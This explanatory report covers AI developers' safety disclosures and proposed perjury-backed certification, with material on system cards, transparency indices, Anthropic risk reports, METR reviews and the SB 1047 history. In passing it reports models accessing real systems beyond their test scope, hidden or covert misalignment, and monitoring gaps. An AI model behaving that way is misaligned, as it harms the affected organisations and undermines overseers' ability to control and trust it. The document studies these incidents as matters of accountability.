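# AI developers' safety statements: public disclosure and sworn certification of safety test results

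## What a developer can say about its safety tests, and what the law does if it is false

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release and report some of what they find. Many publish a system card, a document that comes with a model and describes its tests and safeguards. A developer can also send its results to a regulator in confidence, or have a named officer sign a certification, which declares that certain facts are true or that the company has met its duties. An officer who signs under oath or under penalty of perjury personally commits a crime if they knowingly certify something false.

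US laws on frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, rely on public reports. California's SB 53 also bans misleading statements. None of these laws requires an officer to swear to a test result, although an earlier California bill, SB 1047, at one stage included certification under penalty of perjury. Company accounting and cybersecurity regulation have used signed certifications for years. Whether AI testing should use them too depends on what an officer would be swearing to and how the law already treats a developer that lies in an unsworn statement.

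### A test with 153 novices

Developers want to know whether a model would help a person with little training do dangerous biology. The most direct way to find out is to put such people in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind, run in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have the internet alone. For eight weeks they worked without guidance on five tasks that together simulate reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no protocols. The models ran without safety classifiers, the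 filters that block dangerous requests in normal use.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, a difference that chance easily explains. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling the tasks afterwards, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a mild hindrance) to 2.62 (a great deal of help).

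AI did not help the novices finish, but it probably helped them get further. A different test showed a larger benefit. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on biology problems that people solve at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and on three of the four problem sets with an expert baseline, they beat experts who had only the internet.

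### Four ways to report the result

A research organisation, Active Site, ran the laboratory trial with its collaborators. Suppose a developer had run it on its own model and got the same numbers. The table gives illustrative wording for four kinds of statement about that result.

| Form | Who speaks | Who reads it | What it might assert | Who is liable if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The company | Anyone | "Access to the model did not significantly raise completion (5.2% against 6.6%)." | The company, under laws on misleading public statements |
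| Confidential filing | The company, through the employee who submits it | The regulator | The same figures, with the protocol, the raw data and the steps where AI helped | The company and anyone who knowingly lied, where a false-statement law covers the agency |
| Statement of compliance (unsworn) | The company, often through an officer | The regulator | "We have assessed this model as the law requires." | The company, under the law that demands the statement; false-statement law may also apply |
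| Sworn certification | A named officer | Whoever the law designates | "I certify under penalty of perjury that the trial took place as described and that these figures are true." | The officer, personally and criminally |

A system card leaves the developer the most freedom, including the freedom to revise it. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a dated list of changes, and the entry for September 22, 2026 records that the company had updated some of its alignment evaluations and put the new results in an appendix. Logging changes openly is good practice, but when a card can be revised, anyone who wants to hold the company to a statement in it has to establish which version was up on which day, a problem that a signed and dated declaration doesn't have.

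Publishing full biology test results is risky, because an account of exactly which steps a model made easier would help someone trying to cause harm. Developers therefore redact passages before publication. Anthropic released its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all its Claude models, in redacted form in August. A confidential filing could include the missing passages, but then only the regulator could check them. When a score is public, outsiders can run their own tests and compare the results. The biosecurity group SecureBio did this for an OpenAI model, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, on three of four knowledge benchmarks, the model scored higher than any the group had previously tested.

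Unlike the other statements, the statement of compliance need not contain a test result. A developer whose novices finished 5% of the time and one whose novices finished 60% of the time could both truthfully sign the sentence in the table.

### What perjury requires

The one bill that tried to put AI developers under penalty of perjury was in California, so the state's criminal code helps show what that threat means. Public.Law's *Penal Code section 118* covers people who lie after taking an oath and people who "certify" something false under penalty of perjury, where state law permits certification in that form. On that wording, a company could not turn a blog post into sworn evidence just by adding a declaration under penalty of perjury, because some law has to provide for the certification.

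The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025), a standard jury instruction, lists the elements of perjury. The signer must have made the statement under oath or under penalty of perjury, and known they were doing so. The statement must be material and false, and the signer must have known it was false and made it willfully, intending to certify falsely. A written certificate counts only once the signer has delivered it to someone, intending it to circulate as true.

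Materiality would be hard to decide in an AI case. In court proceedings, a statement is material if it would probably influence the outcome. According to the notes to the instruction, this definition does not fit required disclosure forms, and the judge should supply a suitable one. A court trying an officer over the certified results of the novice trial would have to decide, perhaps for the first time, whether the difference between the certificate's 5.2% and the true figure of 7% is material.

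Section 118, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*, bars a perjury conviction when the only proof of falsity is one witness's testimony. If an engineer testified that the real completion rate was higher, prosecutors would need further evidence, such as a log file or a colleague's testimony. If they allege several falsehoods in one document, the jurors must also agree on at least one particular statement that was false. This is a reason to have developers swear to a short certificate rather than a two-hundred-page system card.

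A signer who believed the statement is not guilty of perjury, even if the belief was wrong. Section 125 of the code seems to conflict with this. In FindLaw's text, it treats an unqualified statement of something one does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement of something one knows to be false. *People v. Bass* (Fourt, 1959) upheld the conviction of a man who had sworn that a doctor gave him narcotics and a form of prescription, though the doctor he named had never treated him. Bass argued that he had been drunk at the time and had relied on what the form said. The court answered that he had, at the very least, spoken recklessly about a matter he did not know to be true, which might well be perjury, and it contrasted him with a person who makes an honest mistake. It also held that section 125 must be read together with section 118.

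Under this rule, a chief executive who studies the trial data, believes the 5.2% figure and signs is safe from conviction even if the spreadsheet turns out to be wrong. One who signs a flat assertion without looking at the data risks conviction. But section 125 covers only unqualified statements, so if a law let officers choose their own wording, their lawyers would presumably add "to the best of my knowledge" to every line. A legislature that wanted section 125 to apply would have to write the certification itself and require the officer to review the evidence first. Section 126 sets the penalty, and the California firm Shouse Law gives the maximum as four years in jail or prison.

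### Lying to a federal agency without an oath

Federal perjury law is similar but differs in the state of mind it requires. Under *18 U.S. Code § 1621*, the crime is to swear to a material matter that one "does not believe to be true", so prosecutors must show that the person did not believe the statement. The Congressional Research Service's *Perjury Under Federal Law* (2010) notes that courts exclude falsehoods that come from confusion, mistake or faulty memory. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, both for perjury and for getting another person to commit it. The second offence would matter if an executive pressured the head of a safety team to sign a false certification.

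Where federal law requires or permits a sworn written statement, *28 U.S. Code § 1746* lets a person instead sign and date a declaration that the statement is true "under penalty of perjury", without a notary or an oath. The declaration has the same force as a sworn statement, except in a few cases such as depositions and oaths of office. Congress added this provision in 1976. A false declaration can be prosecuted as perjury, though case law on such declarations is extremely limited, according to *1759. Perjury Cases*, an archived page from the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors.

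The oath matters less than this suggests, because *18 U.S. Code § 1001* makes it a crime to lie to the federal government even in an unsworn statement. The section covers anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within federal jurisdiction. The maximum sentence in most cases is five years, the same as for perjury. If a developer's employee emailed a federal agency that 5.2% of novices had succeeded, knowing that the figure was 30%, the email alone could be a felony. TRAC's *18 USC Sec. 1001*, a page that tracks federal cases, counted 190 convictions under the statute in fiscal year 2026 by about March.

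The unsworn offence, section 1001, is in some respects wider than perjury. Perjury punishes what the signer states, so an officer who swore truthfully to the completion rate but left out the better results in cell culture would have sworn to nothing false. Section 1001 also covers anyone who "falsifies, conceals, or covers up by any trick, scheme, or device" a material fact, or who uses a document knowing that it contains a false entry. The last clause would cover a developer that gave an agency its own system card knowing that it contained an invented score. The text of section 1001 also has no counterpart to California's rule about the single witness.

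At the federal level, an oath does tie the statement to an identifiable person. In a large company, one team may run a trial, another may summarise it and a third may send the summary to the agency, so the employee who made a false statement may never have known it was false. If the law also requires the person who signs the certification to examine the evidence, that person will find it much harder to plead ignorance.

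Section 1001 would not usually apply to a filing with a California agency, because such a filing is not, on its face, a matter within federal jurisdiction. The current frontier AI laws in the United States are state laws, and a penalty of perjury would change the most under those laws.

Consumer-protection law covers statements to the public, which perjury law and section 1001 ordinarily do not. The Federal Trade Commission Act and similar state statutes forbid deceptive practices in commerce. Securities law also forbids companies to mislead investors about facts that matter to them. Violations lead mostly to fines, damages and court orders. How easily these laws apply depends on a statement's wording. Anthropic's launch page *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards". Courts often treat a word like "strong"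 as sales talk, so a false percentage would be far easier to sue over.

### Facts, procedures and judgements

The same difficulty arises when a developer makes a statement under oath. "We ran this test and got this score" is a claim of fact. "We followed our framework", meaning the developer's published rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, is a claim about procedure. "The model is safe" is a judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, contains all three kinds of statement.

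The facts include two scores on long virology tasks, 0.81 and 0.87, which can be checked against the records. The company calls a result above 0.80 notable. But a sworn score would need to specify the version of the test. On a set of virology questions with images, the card gives 0.59 for Claude Mythos 5 and 0.55 for Claude Opus 5. On the older version of the same test, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 5 scored 0.59, which reverses their order. A certificate that named the test but not the version could be true or false depending on which version's results were used to check it.

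Claims about procedure can be proved only as far as the procedure is specific. Which version of a model was tested is a matter of record, but the September card is imprecise about it. Its summary of findings says that all evaluations "in this section" used the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it says that several biology scores came from an earlier version without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the scores. That is a good reason, and the two passages are perhaps consistent if "this section" is read narrowly, but an officer certifying the first statement under penalty of perjury would want it rewritten. Other parts of the procedure leave room for discretion. Anthropic may skip costly tests, such as trials with human participants, when it judges that a model does "not push the frontier".

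The judgements concern thresholds, one of which, CB-1, covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. The company says in the card that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model crosses this threshold, and it treats Mythos 5.1 as if it did. A higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. The company concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model falls short of it. The experts it consulted disagreed. Two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third rated it zero.

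A threshold's wording can also be ambiguous. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic conceded that on "a very literal reading" of CB-2 as then worded, that model and many others already gave significant help to the people in question. The company said this was not the risk it had in mind and it would probably revise the text. By September the definition depended instead on whether a model could stand in for scarce human experts. An officer who swore in April that the model did not cross the threshold would have been relying on the company's interpretation of the wording.

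Developers can turn part of a judgement into a fact by setting a cutoff in advance. The April card describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic would have called the result notable if the group with the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 errors, but it averaged 4.3. An officer could swear to that comparison with little worry. But meeting or missing a cutoff does not settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The September model scored above the 0.80 cutoff on both virology tasks, and Anthropic concluded in the card only that its capabilities "may cross" CB-1. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next model's card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the model did not reach CB-2, but complained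 that nobody could tell what higher number would have triggered it.

Section 1621 covers a sworn opinion that the signer does not hold. It would apply to an officer who swore that, in their opinion, the model gives novices no significant help, after writing to a colleague that it plainly does. Without that message, the prosecutor would have to argue from the science. The defence could cite a laboratory trial with completion rates of 5.2% and 6.6%, and the prosecution could cite a computer-based study that found a fourfold gain.

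## Safety reports that developers publish by choice

For now, the public learns about safety tests mostly from documents that developers write, edit and release themselves. California's SB 53 has made some of these disclosures compulsory, and OpenAI uses its system cards to comply, but companies still choose most of what goes in. Anthropic also issues periodic risk reports on its models and lets outsiders review them. That makes it the best-documented company here, and many of the known flaws in voluntary reporting are Anthropic's partly because critics have less to examine when a developer discloses little.

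### What a system card contains

A typical 2026 card covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and how the model behaves when it has a chance to deceive people or break rules. Anthropic's cards also include short reports by METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models do software and research work on their own. These reports show roughly how much an outsider can find out before a release.

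For the card on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic provided: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had 10 business days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Three weeks later, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 included a similar summary, in which METR (2026) considered whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR did not try to verify that the company had complied with any threshold in its policies, or to assess whether the model was aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developer intends. METR's name in the card does not imply that it endorses Anthropic's conclusions about safety.

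When a test is too easy, its scores establish only a minimum for the model's abilities. In June METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, which solved some that every public model METR had previously tried had failed. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from these results and said it would need to develop more hard tasks. It judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on the general trend and on a little further evidence from Anthropic.

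Developers publish a card when they release a model, so a model that only employees use may never get one. Anthropic had such a model in the summer of 2026. It was more capable than Mythos 5, and staff used it heavily to write software and generate training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The public learned about it from the company's August risk report, which calls it "Model 2".

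### Measuring what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to measure how open developers are. It covers companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. A company earns one point for each of 100 specific things it discloses, such as the computing power it used in training or the results of its risk evaluations. Roughly a third of these indicators concern what goes into a model, a third the model itself, and a third its distribution and use. Because the index measures disclosure, not accuracy, a bad test result earns the same point as a good one, and an invented result presumably would too.

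The index's first two editions help explain the latest score. Bommasani and colleagues launched the index in October 2023 with *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which covered ten developers and found an average score of 37 out of 100. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the team asked 19 developers to report on each indicator themselves. Fourteen did, and the average rose to 58, with gains of six to seven points in each of the three groups of indicators. Asking evidently led companies to disclose more, since much of the improvement came from information they had never made public before, covering about 17 indicators per company on average. But the average excluded developers that sent no report, and a company that expected a poor score had a reason not to take part.

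In December 2025 the average fell 18 points to 40. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) presents this as a deterioration, and part of it surely was. But the team had also added new indicators, such as how companies acquire data and monitor use, and had scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the drop does not mean that a typical company disclosed a third less than the year before. The spread between companies is more informative. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

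The 2025 team found that companies tend to publish safety test results but say too little about how they got them. Outsiders often cannot reproduce an evaluation, and few third parties take part. Companies also rarely report how much the test questions overlap with the training data, which matters because a model may have memorised the answers. Sworn certification of a score alone would not solve any of these problems.

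Another test of voluntary disclosure is whether companies kept their promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. They agreed, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and publish reports on the capabilities and limits of significant new models. That September the White House (2023) announced eight more signatories, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the public conduct of all 16 companies against a detailed guide based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was slightly above half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

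Those figures depend on what companies had made public. The 17% means that, two years after the promise, outsiders could not tell whether most signatories had kept it. It does not show that thieves could easily have taken the weights, because a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero.

Google was late to report on the safety of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it did not clearly break a promise. It made the model available on March 25, 2025, and published no account of its safety tests until it released a short model card on April 16, three weeks later. In the meantime, it explained that the model was an experimental release. The July 2023 commitments applied to models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier". Gemini 2.5 Pro arguably qualified, since it led several public rankings at its launch, but the commitments set no deadline for publishing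 a report.

### Anthropic's case for "low" risk

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described Anthropic's first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties the company might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing catastrophic risk. They concluded that the risk from misaligned models acting on their own was very low but not negligible. They released the report with an internal review and a review by METR.

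The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers models as they stood on July 15. In it, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to incidents in which its models had attacked outside computer systems during tests.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz goes through Anthropic's argument claim by claim. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that is, to be good at doing something harmful without revealing it in their written reasoning or actions. It then divides misalignment into the kinds it knows about, unknown kinds that would appear across many situations, and unknown kinds limited to particular contexts. For each, it estimates how likely the problem is, how much harm would follow, and how much of that harm its safeguards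 would prevent. It expects little catastrophic harm from the misalignment it knows about. It considers pervasive hidden misalignment very unlikely, because its tests would probably have revealed it, and is less sure about the context-dependent kind. These claims lead to a risk rating of "very low", which Anthropic raised one step because its uncertainty had grown.

Anthropic concedes in the report that if its claim about covert capabilities is wrong, many of its other claims fail too, and that it might have underestimated those capabilities. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now. He is less convinced that Anthropic would catch a model that misbehaved, because the company had already overlooked a large problem. Its models might have had unintended internet access in about 141,000 test runs, and Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

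Even so, the report changed his mind. He had been sceptical of risk reports and now thinks they reveal a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. The company admitted that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, that agents with access to sensitive resources had once run without monitoring, and that it had repeatedly exposed models' written reasoning to grading. Such grading can teach a model to write reasoning that pleases the grader, which makes the reasoning less useful as a warning sign. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's security content, notes that Anthropic also discovered an eleven-month gap in its safety classifiers and raised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

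A company's lawyers would be unlikely to approve all of these admissions in a document that an officer had to sign under penalty of perjury. The admissions are true, so swearing to them would not be perjury, but lawyers usually advise people to include only what the law requires in a sworn statement.

### What METR saw and the public did not

Anthropic gave METR the internal version of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from that document alone in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and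 were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

A rating based on what models cannot do stops being valid as they improve. On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. If the reviewers are right, Anthropic will need better evidence about its safeguards to justify the same rating for a much stronger model.

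The internal version also contained examples, withheld from the public one, that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There are good reasons not to publish the details of how monitoring fails, but people who had only the public version were likely to overestimate a safeguard on which Anthropic's argument partly depends. An oath would not necessarily have helped, since perjury law punishes false statements, not omissions.

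For its review of an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received non-public evidence, including an unredacted version of the text. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of AI automating research and development, which the company had rated very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because other evidence had appeared since, including METR's own tests of the model. It also expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

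An outside reviewer caught the miscounted survey answer after the report was published. If an officer had been required to check the survey figures before certifying them, the error might never have reached the report.

By the autumn METR had much wider access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, draws on a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. Anthropic had said in August that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace of progress, and that it was less confident of this than before. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

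Readers cannot settle the disagreement because they cannot see a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released the same day. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than silent omission, but the public has to trust METR's account of the missing evidence much as it would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic's.

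Some critics think this trust is misplaced. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. For the October review, Anthropic also had the right to veto publication.

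METR's record is evidence against the harsher version of this criticism. Anthropic let the October review appear without redactions, and METR says that it changed none of its conclusions during the company's review of the text. METR's published findings are also unflattering. But Anthropic can stop working with METR after an unwelcome report, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

### Speed, and the freedom to change the rules

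Voluntary disclosure can be fast. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic described three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published on September 9, added a fourth incident. Anthropic explained that it had used an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed one set, and Anthropic found the fourth incident there while assembling transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

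The July count was wrong, apparently in good faith. If an error had carried a penalty, a cautious company might have kept searching through August and published nothing until September. Reporting quickly looks like the better choice here, since Anthropic corrected the count within six weeks. It would look worse if the correction had depended only on the company's own curiosity, but Anthropic found the gap because it was preparing to show its records to someone else.

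Other bodies can also disclose safety problems, whether or not the developer chooses to. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a cybersecurity exercise in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. In October, Anthropic examined the same runs in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which it published alongside an independent report. Anthropic could add its own explanation, but the incident was already public.

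A company that reports under its own policy can also rewrite the policy. Between the February and August reports, Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons (CB-2). It also changed which dates a report covers, how it handles redactions and how it reviews the reports. Some of these changes may well be improvements, and any sensible company would eventually fix a badly worded threshold. Mowshowitz accepts that, but wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing should not count. He now expects any leading developer to move a threshold, or find another way to ignore it, when its model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

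### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, the heads of large AI companies made new voluntary promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as President Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

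The one-page text calls for four layers of control over frontier models. First, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check the controls again, an idea legislators have also taken up. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from all these people and make sure the company acts on them. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

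The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A company that falsely told the public it was following the accord might face a claim under ordinary laws against deceptive statements. A company that dropped the outside audit without saying so would be much harder to pursue legally, and outsiders might never find out.

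The signatories left open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord asks for less disclosure than the White House did three years earlier. The companies that signed in 2023 promised to publish reports on their significant new models, whereas under the four layers of the 2026 accord, as Mascellino describes them, the findings go to a committee of the company's own board.

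## California's SB 1047: certification under penalty of perjury, proposed and withdrawn

The 2026 accord leaves a company's safety findings with its own board. Two years earlier, a California bill would have required developers to send such findings to a state office in a certificate signed by an executive, who could have gone to prison for lying. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024 to prevent disasters such as a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage or mass deaths from a biological weapon. He dropped the penalty of perjury in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, so no developer ever signed a certificate under it.

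### How the clause changed

In the March draft, the oath applied to a claim about safety. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A developer that could exclude this certified so under penalty of perjury and gave its reasons. A developer that couldn't had to adopt safeguards, including a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol, and certify its compliance every year. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual certification. The summary in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) mentions perjury only for the claim made before training.

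By June 5, the draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had eased the standard for exemption and extended the penalty of perjury to more statements. To avoid most of the duties, a developer now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that its model was not hazardous. The penalty of perjury covered this claim and two other documents. The first was a certification after training, which had to include the "specific methodology and results of the capability testing", the closest the bill came to requiring sworn test results. The second was an annual certification of "compliance with the requirements of this section", in which the officer also had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities, report the outcome of testing and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would not be enough.

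All this would have gone to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. The Division would have reviewed the annual certifications and published a summary of its findings, but not the certifications themselves.

Later that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing the exemption, and with it the sworn claim before training. According to its *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), developers would still have had to certify their compliance to the Division each year, and from 2028 would also have needed a certificate from an outside auditor. The committee thought the bill's requirements "not onerous" because they applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train and resembled assessments developers already claimed to perform.

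Wiener's August amendments removed the Division and the oath from the bill. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin explained the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. "Certifications of compliance" became "statements of compliance", and developers would send them to the state's Attorney General. The table compares the June 5 draft with the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

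| | June 5 draft | Bill as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed each year | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | The same |
| Penalty of perjury | Yes | No |
| What the signer asserted | Compliance, the model's hazardous capabilities and the outcome of testing | Compliance, the critical harms the model might cause, the outcome of the assessment and how the signer had checked |
| What the state received | The certifications, with test methods and results, and the full safety protocol | The statement, plus redacted copies of the protocol and the audit report, with full copies on request |
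| What the public could read | The Division's summary | The redacted protocol and audit report |

The final bill did not require anyone to publish the statement of compliance. Its exemption from California's public-records law covered the protocol and the audit report but did not mention the statement, so a journalist might have obtained the statement by request, unless some other exemption applied.

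The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, the Senate agreed to the amended version by 30 to 9 the next day, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, according to the legislative history on LegiPlex. By the time of these votes, the bill no longer required certification under penalty of perjury, so the veto was not a decision about that requirement. Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models. Its report led to a successor bill, SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes as "much narrower".

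### Could an honest mistake have led to prison?

Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, organised a letter against the bill. The letter warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as Transformer reported in *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The warning was wrong, but other critics had a better argument.

In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Andrew Ng, the computer scientist behind the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that even leading researchers were not sure what harms a model might cause. He asked how a team of developers was supposed to work this out and then declare it under penalty of perjury. Anthropic still had this difficulty with its own weapons threshold in 2026.

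The bill's standards were also uncertain. The June 5 draft's only definition of "reasonable assurance" was that it did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". The draft also required developers that could not claim the exemption to implement "all covered guidance", which included industry best practices and whatever the Division issued. An officer would have sworn to compliance with rules that could change during the year. Ng feared that a prosecutor might persuade a jury, years after a model's release, that safeguards that seemed sensible at the time had not been "reasonable".

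Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, made the most careful case against the perjury provision in a letter to Wiener on August 2. The firm said it knew of no earlier law that made software developers certify a product's risks under penalty of perjury before selling it. It objected that the certificate required estimates, such as the "magnitude" of harms a model might "reasonably" cause. It argued that officers would have to choose which risks to mention and might face charges for leaving out an unlikely but dire consequence.

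Wiener had already answered earlier versions of these complaints. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), he compared the certificate to a tax return or a driver's licence application, where lying is also a crime. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," he wrote, and he added that incorrect predictions about how a model will perform are not perjury either. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) agreed with him, quoting the legal requirement that a perjurer know the statement is false. It added that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win even less often, because intent is hard to prove.

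Wiener was right that honest mistakes are not perjury. The Judicial Council of California's notes to its jury instruction on perjury trace that rule to an 1898 case. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that the standard was "willfulness", meaning a willingness to do the act and knowledge of the facts. But perjury also requires a specific intent to testify falsely, for which the notes cite a 1982 case. Jurors may also treat an attempt to correct a statement as a sign that the signer did not intend to lie. This would help an officer whose company corrects a statement, as Anthropic did with its count of cybersecurity incidents.

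Ng's fear of hindsight was reasonable, but it concerned the civil part of the bill. Under the June 5 draft, a claim to the exemption was "unreasonable" if the developer had overlooked a foreseeable risk, including one that a rival had identified by the time of release. An honest but careless developer could therefore lose a lawsuit and pay a fine. The draft excused good-faith errors about the exemption if the developer reported them within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it complied.

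Other complaints matched the bill's text more closely than Wiener acknowledged. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that the exemption would force developers to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. That overstated even the early drafts, but their wording, "reasonably exclude the possibility", was demanding, and the legislature did soften it. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) warned in *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* that a developer could be jailed for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the Division. This was correct if the misrepresentation was knowing. But the same page gave the impression that every developer would have to certify its model as harmless and also adopt a long list of safeguards, when the certificate was a way to avoid most of those safeguards.

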